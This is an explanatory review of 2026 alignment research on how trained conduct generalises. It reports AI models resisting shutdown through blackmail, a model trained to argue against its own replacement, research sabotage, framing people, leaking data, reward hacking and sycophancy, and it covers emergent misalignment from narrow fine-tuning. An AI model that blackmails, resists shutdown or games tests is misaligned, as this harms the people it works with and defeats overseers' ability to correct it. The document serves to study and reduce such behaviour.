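Developers also use demonstrations to teach language models how to behave. Serious misconduct tends to arise in unusual situations, and nobody can demonstrate the right response to all of them, so the training has to carry over to cases unlike the examples. Worked reasoning helped skills carry over in the mathematics and puzzle experiments. In 2026, several groups tested whether giving reasons also helps conduct carry over.

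### Good behaviour tied to a format

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them with fictional scenarios that offer a chance to do something wrong. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, attributes the Claude 4 models' misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. When the models had to act on their own with tools such as email, they seem to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught them about AI systems in stories. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other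 than Claude. Its good conduct was over-specific, because it depended partly on the name Claude and on the chat format.

A reinforcement learning experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but varied the instructions more and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misconduct in the test scenarios then fell somewhat faster during training.

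### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried demonstrations that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The researchers collected a model's responses to these scenarios and used another model to discard those that chose the unethical option. About 10,000 approved transcripts remained. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on these, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

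| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons in the responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the approved transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, although every transcript showed the right decision in a situation much like the test. This may be partly because the model was already likely to write such responses. When a model trains on a random sample of its own answers, the updates cancel out on average, because each token appears as often as the model predicts. If most of the answers were already good, removing the bad ones leaves the average update close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues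 don't test this explanation. They also tried filtering with a preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, but this worked even less well.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. In the new responses, the model made the same decisions as before but discussed the ethics more often. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 per cent. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with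 each dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

When a model has trained on near-copies of a test, a low rate of misbehaviour on that test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

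### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, users described situations in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model advised them. The AI itself faced no temptation in any of the scenarios. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The response compares the speed of automation with the risk of cutting off people's power. It declines to recommend a number and suggests that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide.

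Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, about 28 times as much data. The model trained on advice also had the least misconduct of the models compared on a broader automated assessment.

To make this dataset, Claude wrote the users' requests, revised them and drafted answers. It then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When Claude skipped revising the requests, misconduct after training was 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. When it skipped rewriting the answers, misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than the 22 per cent before training.

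Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The rewriting experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because a rewrite can improve an answer's recommendation, thoroughness and tone along with its reasons. The discarded drafts also came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution. The near-copies have a similar problem. An instruction to leave final decisions to people is a rule of conduct, so the better responses may have shown the model a different attitude as well as more explanation. A cleaner test would compare answers that give the same recommendation equally well, with and without the reasons.

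The advice was also not fully independent of the test. Claude devised the dilemmas after reading a summary of the misconduct that worried the researchers, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The situations differed from those in the test, but the principles behind them were chosen with that misconduct in mind.

Anthropic produced the training data, trained the models and ran the tests itself. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its blackmail test. The score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, because that model's training, like Sonnet 4.5's, included near-copies of the test scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action on its own. Kutasov and colleagues add that other developers may get different results, since the methods were developed around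 Anthropic's models and training systems.

### A sentence about boxes

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on models small enough to retrain many times. For the boxed-answer experiment from the first section, they trained Qwen3-4B on 150 solved mathematics problems, then repeated the training with the same sentence added to the start of every solution. The table shows how often each version boxed its answers outside mathematics.

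| Sentence at the start of each solution | Answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question." | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

From the examples alone, the model learned little more than to box answers to mathematics questions. A statement that the model always boxes its answers contradicts that narrow rule, so adding it makes the examples much less ambiguous. The statement doesn't give a reason for the boxes, and De la Fuente and Conmy describe it as a deliberately weak substitute for the ethical explanations in Anthropic's data.

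In the version in the table's third row, training raised the probability of the sentence and the worked solution but never of the boxed answer. The model still boxed nearly all its answers, apparently because it had learned to write the sentence and then acted on it. Putting the sentence at the start of a model's reply, without any training on it, also made the model more likely to box its answer. A related model still boxed 95.6 per cent of its answers when versions of the sentence appeared anywhere from the first to the fifth sentence of its training solutions.

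The irrelevant sentences count against a simple version of the claim about reasons. "This is one question from a larger set of problems" doesn't mention boxes, but adding it produced about 62 per cent of the improvement that the relevant sentence did. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, but they suggest that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. A fixed opening may also make a new reply look more like the training data, so that the model continues in the same way. This can't fully explain the result, because other fixed openings produced only 13 to 17 per cent of the improvement.

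A reader who compared only the first two rows would credit the whole gain to the content of the stated rule. Readers could make the same mistake with Anthropic's results, since longer and more deliberate responses might change a model's conduct partly through their form. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version with equally long but irrelevant discussion.

### Spiders and shutdowns

De la Fuente and Conmy also varied the reasons given for the same recommendations. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions that involve animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. GPT-4.1 wrote an answer that considered the animal's welfare, then rewrote it to make that concern more explicit. For comparison, it wrote a third version with the same recommendation but practical reasons instead of moral ones. In the spider example, all three versions recommend moving the spider, but the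 practical version's reason is that this avoids a mess.

A judge model then scored answers to 200 new prompts for concern about animal welfare. Models trained on either version with moral reasons scored higher than the original model and the one trained on the practical version. The training didn't make them raise the subject everywhere. For example, a request for help with a software project got an ordinary technical answer.

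Unlike Anthropic's experiments, this comparison holds the recommended action fixed. But the judge scored how much concern for animals an answer expressed, and the practical version of the training data contained almost none. The model trained on that version therefore had few examples of the behaviour being scored. A test that counted only whether the model recommended sparing the spider would show more clearly whether the reasons affect what it does.

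Another experiment taught the model to argue against being shut down. The training answers cited what would be lost, such as unfinished work and knowledge of the user. The researchers then placed the model in 36 conversations about shutdown or replacement. In one, the model worked for a university help desk. When a user repeatedly asked for a short note about an account migration, it kept recommending that the university leave it running. The training answers with the most explicit first-person reasons produced the strongest resistance.

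The comparison version removed the model's personal stake but still included the argument that the system should be kept because replacing it would be disruptive. De la Fuente and Conmy accept that this experiment compares two kinds of reason, so it can't establish what happens when no reason is given. The experiment does show that explanations can strengthen unwanted behaviour as well as good conduct.

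### The same cheeses, two values

A developer can also supply the reasons before the demonstrations, in a separate stage of training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. After pretraining, the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on approved conversations.

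Li and colleagues illustrated the method with cheese preferences. The training conversations expressed opinions such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might hold these opinions because they like affordable things, American things, or the taste of those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

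The copies generalised the preferences differently. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on documents about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations also contributed, since copies trained on the documents without them adopted the values less strongly.

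For a Bayesian learner, Li and colleagues' documents would act as a prior. Both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, so the conversations can't determine which one the model adopts. Most developers leave that to pretraining, but the documents let them influence it.

### From cheese to misconduct

Li and colleagues then applied the method to tests like Anthropic's email scenario. Their spec explained how fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations with one question and one answer, whereas in the tests the model had to use tools to work through a company's emails and discover for itself that it might be replaced.

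| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor approved conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Approved conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then approved conversations | 5% | 7% |

The baseline in the middle row follows the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a spec before it answers. For Qwen2.5, the documents produced most of the improvement. For Qwen3, the baseline alone removed 40 of the 54 percentage points, which left less for the documents to remove. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also beat the baseline. Reasons can therefore help even when the demonstrations don't contain them.

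The advantage depends on the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues varied this number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. To match fine-tuning alone, the combined method needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, it needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning in the demonstrations and 10 times fewer with it. These ratios don't account for the documents the combined method also requires. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods. Each result comes from a single training run.

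Li and colleagues released some of their models, and De la Fuente and Conmy tested two based on Qwen3. The misconduct rate was 12.3 per cent for the model trained on demonstrations alone and 4.3 per cent for the one also trained on the documents. These rates are averages over two scenarios. Leaks of company data fell from 20.0 per cent to zero, but the rate at which the model let a person die rose from 4.7 to 8.7 per cent. With 300 runs for each figure, that rise is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

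To check whether the good conduct would last, they continued training both models on harmless instructions with Qwen3's own answers. At the worst point, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the original Qwen3, while the model also trained on the documents had lost 39 per cent. These figures also come from a single training run for each model. Both models had earlier become worse at science questions, probably because their training examples came from another model, and the extra training restored some of that ability.

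### Explanations or more detailed rules

Li and colleagues also used the documents to compare reasons with rules. They started with a spec of five rules and wrote two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that split the rules into many narrower ones. The two longer specs were equal in length, and they used the same amount of training data for all three.

Adding detail to the rules and adding explanations both reduced misconduct, so explanations aren't the only way to improve how rules generalise. Explanations worked better against one kind of error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the plain rules, 12 per cent with the detailed ones and 2 per cent with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. Since the two expanded specs were the same length, this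 is better evidence for the value of reasons than a comparison with a shorter text would be. However, the figures rely on the researchers' reading of the models' stated reasoning, which may not be what determined the models' actions.

### When the content of the documents hardly matters

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, a second copy on the same number of documents about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. The documents described each system's choice and explained why it had rejected the alternative. All three copies then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

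On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy trained on documents about good conduct did best and the copy trained on documents about misconduct did worst. On tests that resembled ordinary conversations, these two copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. The copy trained on the misconduct documents was ahead on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, though it did worse on a blackmail test. In tests where the model used tools, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

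OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped on the conversation tests by making the topic of AI conduct more prominent, whichever behaviour they described. If so, comparing documents about good conduct only against no documents wouldn't show whether the conduct they describe matters. But OpenAI's experiment differed from Li and colleagues' because it used fictional scenarios instead of a spec for the model itself, and didn't follow them with demonstrations of good conduct. Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without such demonstrations.

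Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents and few demonstrations. They trained a Claude model on discussions of Anthropic's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed by a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the documents weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behaviour. This conflicts with OpenAI's result. Several differences could explain the conflict, including that Anthropic's documents described the character of the model being trained and that its reinforcement learning included safety tasks.

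The models still didn't fully take on that character. They gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they believe themselves, and this gap remained after training on high-quality conversations. A model can learn a description of good conduct as a fact about Claude without applying all of it to itself.

### Why removing bad examples often fails

Instead of adding reasons, a developer could go through the training data and remove every example of bad conduct. This should work best if the conduct comes from fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that this is largely true of two Gemini models. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning alone, they behaved much like the finished versions on a range of safety tests.

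Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of the company's interpretability team, starts from the observation that filtering this data often works poorly. It considers seven possible explanations:

- Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter.
- The responses carry the trait in a hidden form, even when they have nothing to do with it.
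- The data lead the model to adopt a character that it learned in pretraining, along with the character's other traits.
- The model infers a character from the responses, and the trait fits that character.
- The prompts don't cover the relevant situations, so the model falls back on pretraining.
- The choice of prompts itself encourages the trait.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

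To narrow these down, the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an openly released model, and varied only the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model still resorted to blackmail in a test scenario and doubted that the year was 2026. With the original answers in the Olmo data, which came from other models, both traits largely disappeared. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also removed them.

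This suggests that the answers were the main source of these two traits, and it shows that pretraining had not fixed them permanently. Gemini also expressed negative emotions when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, but this third trait became weaker with the new prompts, regardless of who had written the answers.

The team then looked for the answers responsible. They found 734 prompts with an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 with an answer that involved role-play. When they replaced Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's, the confusion about dates disappeared, although all the other answers still came from Gemini. Replacing the role-play answers in the same way eliminated the blackmail. But when they deleted those prompts and answers instead, the traits barely changed.

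Deletion and replacement both remove the suspicious answers, but replacement also shows the model what to do in those situations. After deletion, the model has to generalise from the remaining answers, which in this case still came from a teacher with the trait. Google DeepMind can't say whether the trait carries over because the answers suggest a whole character or because milder forms of the behaviour remain in the data. Very few answers can be enough to have an effect. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1 per cent of the total, increased blackmail in a model otherwise trained on Olmo's answers.

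These are informal results on one family of models, and the team chose the prompt groups by guesswork. The models trained on Olmo's answers were also slightly less likely to notice the opportunity for blackmail, but those that noticed it took it less often, so the drop in blackmail wasn't just due to models missing the opportunity.

The result may also help explain why Anthropic's 10,000 approved transcripts did so little. Filtering removed the responses in which the model misbehaved, but the same model had written the rest. If the shop's staff are curt with customers, deleting their rudest replies still leaves replies written by curt people, and a model trained on them may still be rude to someone with a new kind of complaint. The shop would probably do better to have a considerate colleague answer the same messages.

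## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

The models that boxed answers only in mathematics, or behaved well only in chat, generalised too narrowly from their demonstrations. Fine-tuning on a few similar examples can also have the opposite effect, changing how a model behaves on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. On eight questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning malicious, deceptive or dangerous. It praised Nazis, for instance, and gave harmful medical advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.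 Betley and colleagues called the effect **emergent misalignment**. The data have the same form as positive-only data, though no sensible developer would approve such code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two control datasets and tests them again. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on either dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the request matters because someone who secretly gives flawed code to a user seems malicious, while someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

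The teaching dataset was less harmless than it first appeared. When Dubiński and colleagues added a note to each question saying the answer was for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time. Models trained on secure code still gave almost none. The note had almost no effect in GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning on well-regarded answers can still make a model behave worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the most popular or the least popular answer to each of a set of chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on answers. Both versions led to misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, though the unpopular answers had a larger effect. One possible reason is that further training of any kind can erase part of a model's earlier safety training. The model may then help with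 harmful requests it would previously have refused, without having learned anything malicious from the chemistry answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures.

### Ninety harmless answers

Betley and colleagues next tested training examples that a reviewer would have no reason to reject. They wrote 90 questions about personal details and tastes, with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. None of the answers mentions politics. Each question asks for the answer in an unusual format, and the dataset also includes 3,000 ordinary examples without that format.

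After training on these data, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for the unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues found that, when prompted for the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Evans adds, in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that the model expressed Hitler's political views. Models trained on similar facts about American presidents, including early and less famous ones, took on those presidents' identities.

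A Bayesian learner could draw the same conclusion. If each answer fits one person in ten, independently of the others, then ten answers together fit only one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive today. The model supplies the name from what it learned in pretraining. A reviewer who approves examples one at a time would miss the problem, because no single answer identifies anyone.

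### Why a broad rule can be easier to learn

A neural network can represent the narrow rule "write insecure code when asked for code, and otherwise behave well". Evans thinks training tends to miss this rule because of the character the model plays. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training has it answer as a helpful assistant. Insecure code is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Pretraining text describes many people who are malicious in general, but hardly anyone who sabotages Python code and is otherwise kind and honest. The broad rule, "be malicious in general", therefore has a higher prior than the narrow one.

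Researchers call the character a **persona**. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, a model wrote in its reasoning that it had to adopt a "bad boy persona". This fits Evans's account, but a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. Evans says nobody has a full explanation.

The way training adjusts parameters can also favour the broad rule. Suppose a tiny model has one parameter, *g*, for malice in general and another, *n*, for malice in code. Its logit for a malicious answer is 3*g* + *n* when someone asks for code and 3*g* otherwise. The factor of 3 represents a strong general feature from pretraining. Both parameters start at zero, and training has to raise the logit for code to 4. Each step moves *g* three times as far as *n*, because *g* has three times the effect on the logit. Training therefore ends with *g* = 1.2 and *n* = 0.4, which raises the logit for all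 other requests to 3.6. The narrow solution, *g* = 0 and *n* = 4, fits the code equally well but requires moving the parameters about three times as far.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow solutions in real models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency (how well a change of a given size fits the data) and stability (how well the fit survives small disturbances).

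Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps rises and falls over time. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several of these schedules, looking for a run that fit the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. As they sampled more answers, the differences between runs shrank, and no run stood out. They varied only the schedule, so a different method might still find a narrow solution.

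Adding ordinary data does make the change in behaviour narrower. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when the conversations made up only a tenth of the examples. But when a system prompt told the same model to write its answers as a Python string, 25.0 per cent were misaligned. In the tiny model, the conversations would count against any increase in *g*, so training would have to rely on *n*. GPT-4o seems to have learned to misbehave when a prompt looks like programming, even if the question is about something else.

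The persona account also has to explain why different data produce different kinds of misconduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. If all these models had adopted the same "evil" character, we would not expect this difference. The paper describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

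### Learning to follow instructions from one task

Broad generalisation can also be useful. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), John Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on a single kind of request, such as requests for poems. The models also followed many other kinds of instructions. When asked for a recipe, a model fine-tuned on poetry would write an ordinary recipe, not a poem.

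The poetry examples fit both "write in verse" and "do what the user asks". The model applied the first rule only to requests like those in its training data, but applied the second to nearly all requests. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that learning to follow instructions this broadly takes only a small change, because pretraining has already taught the model how answers relate to questions. To test this, they combined a pretrained model with a few hand-written rules that made it more likely to end its answer as the answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules alone, the model followed instructions, though less well than a model trained on a wide range of instructions.

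Later results from single-task training are mixed. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on Countdown improved performance in programming and science but not in following instructions. Their pretrained model already followed instructions fairly well, so there was less for training on Countdown to improve.

### Does good conduct spread too?

Evans told Qureshi that if a misaligned model were trained to behave very ethically in one small domain, he would expect it to behave better in others. In the interview, this possibility is called "emergent alignment". Evans also points out that it would help developers less than emergent misalignment harms them. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, but developers want a model to show one particular kind of good behaviour nearly all the time. If each of a billion users had a 1-in-1,000 chance of encountering seriously misaligned behaviour,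 about a million people would encounter it.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested the idea with demonstrations in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). They started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse. More than 90 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good answers to harmful requests from one category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the good answers to fit one of four sets of principles. Three sets came from ethical theories that focus on consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to people.

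This produced eight narrowly trained models. On a benchmark that also covers weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. The models also improved on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Models trained on 500 examples from many categories did better, so the improvement from narrow training carried over to other categories but was weaker there.

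The models also generalised the particular ethical outlook of their training answers. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics and authority. Training on answers based on consequences made models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, while training on answers based on duty had the opposite effect. The results for the subordinate assistant were less clear.

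These experiments involve one small model, and the test requests are similar to the training requests. Requests for help with harassment and with a weapon are both harmful, and declining is usually a good answer to both. Insecure code and praise for Nazis have much less in common. The starting model also lacked safety training, whereas Evans's prediction is about a model that has become misaligned.

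OpenAI's evidence shows behaviour generalising further from the training data, but it comes from reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with conversations about health and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. On 17 of 19 tests outside health, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Fourteen of these improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline on another test. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

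When the researchers trained on the same conversations from many fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial behaviour, none of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, so the improvement depended on what the training rewarded. The model trained for beneficial behaviour refused more often, in 23.9 per cent of its answers on alignment tests against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases where neither model refused.

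Training with rewards can penalise bad attempts, so these results don't show what good examples can do alone. For demonstrations, the main evidence comes from the Mistral-7B result and from training Claude on advice to users with dilemmas, which improved how it acted when it faced temptations itself. Both results support Evans's suggestion that good conduct can generalise, but neither comes close to the reliability he asks for.

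### From one system prompt to others

Developers often put the same system prompt in front of every training example, and the learned behaviour may or may not appear without it. For example, OpenAI rewarded a model for using creature metaphors under a prompt that asked for a nerdy persona, and the model then began to mention goblins in conversations without that prompt.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, which it adopts when there is no special prompt and which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. In their explanation, training with a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the prompt evokes a very different persona, training mostly changes what is specific to that prompt.

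They measure how far a behaviour spreads by its **narrowness**. Let *B*(*s*′; *s*) be the rate at which a model trained with prompt *s* shows the behaviour under prompt *s*′, and let *S* be a set of other prompts, none of which asks for the behaviour. The narrowness is

$$\Delta(s) = B(s; s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s'; s).$$

If a model mentions goblins in 63.8 per cent of its answers with the training prompt and 0.4 per cent with the other prompts, its narrowness is 63.4 percentage points. A value near zero means the behaviour is about as common with the other prompts as with the training prompt.

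Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, keeping reasoning short, **sycophancy** (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and **reward hacking** (getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes only the visible tests). They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of behaviour and prompt, with 15 prompts per behaviour, which gave 120 models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an amnesiac and a homunculus.

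Before training, the researchers recorded each model's **activations**, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text. For each prompt, they averaged these over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average with no special prompt. The greater the distance, the narrower the later behaviour tended to be. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. It helps to rank prompts but can't predict exactly how far a behaviour will spread.

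They used **activation patching** to locate the learned behaviour, replacing some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model and checking whether the behaviour became rarer. Patching the activations at the system prompt had the larger effect in models with narrow behaviour. In models with broad behaviour, the larger effect came from patching those at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is the same in every conversation. Patching that marker in one layer of a model trained as a "helpful assistant" reduced reward hacking from 72 to 46 per cent.

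They also tried to change the spread directly. In one experiment, they first trained a model to mention goblins without any special prompt, then trained sycophancy with other prompts. The sycophancy's narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points, but this is weaker evidence because the first stage had already made goblins common under many prompts.

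Another experiment first trained a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to respond to web texts as it would by default. When the model was then taught reward hacking with that prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the extra stage. For goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. One of the controls also fits the theory poorly. Training the model with an "echo" prompt to imitate the amnesiac hardly changed the mentor prompt's distance from the default, yet the narrowness of sycophancy trained with the mentor prompt fell from 26.0 to 16.9, and that of reward hacking rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Distance from the default persona matters, but other effects of earlier training can be nearly as large.

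The theory also suggests a way to limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for changing how the model responds without a special prompt:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid s, x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss for a demonstrated reply *y* to a message *x* with training prompt *s*. In the second, *p*₀ is the original model, *s*₀ means no special prompt, and the KL divergence *D* measures how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the old one. A simpler version, called replay, has the original model answer some messages without the prompt and adds these answers to the training data. The table shows how often, in per cent, Qwen3-4B showed each behaviour after training with "You are a helpful assistant".

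| Training | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| With the penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| With replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 9.2 |

Replay uses only positive examples, which show the model how to answer when the prompt is absent without labelling any goblin as wrong. The model extends this to other prompts. In reinforcement learning, a version of the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under all four test prompts. Reward hacking fell even under the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply, perhaps because the model rarely discovered the cheat in the first place. The model kept most of its improvement in solving the tasks properly.

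### From one subject to others

A behaviour can also spread from one subject to another while the prompt format stays the same. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They then measured how often the trait appeared in those subjects and in others, such as cooking or do-it-yourself repairs.

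For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed a simple relationship. If the trait appears in a share *p* of answers on the training subject and a share *q* on the other subject, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, and about 84 per cent becomes 1. The intercept *α* and slope *β* depend on the pair of subjects. This table shows the formula's results for an invented intercept of −0.5 and two invented slopes.

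| Unsafe answers on the training subject | On the other subject, slope 0.8 | On the other subject, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |
| 97.7% | 86% | 62% |

A lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. In this example, below 50 per cent, a lower slope increases the spread.

The same line fitted models of different designs and sizes. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model and predicted its results from a line fitted to the others, the line typically explained 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent for unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as a model with a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

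Common ways of restraining training mostly moved a model along its line without changing the slope. Shorter training, for example, reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly because the model learned less about the training subject. Updating only the last three layers of the network did lower the slope for unsafe advice. When models were trained on medical examples and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were updated. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers were updated, and nobody has explained why it differed from unsafe advice.

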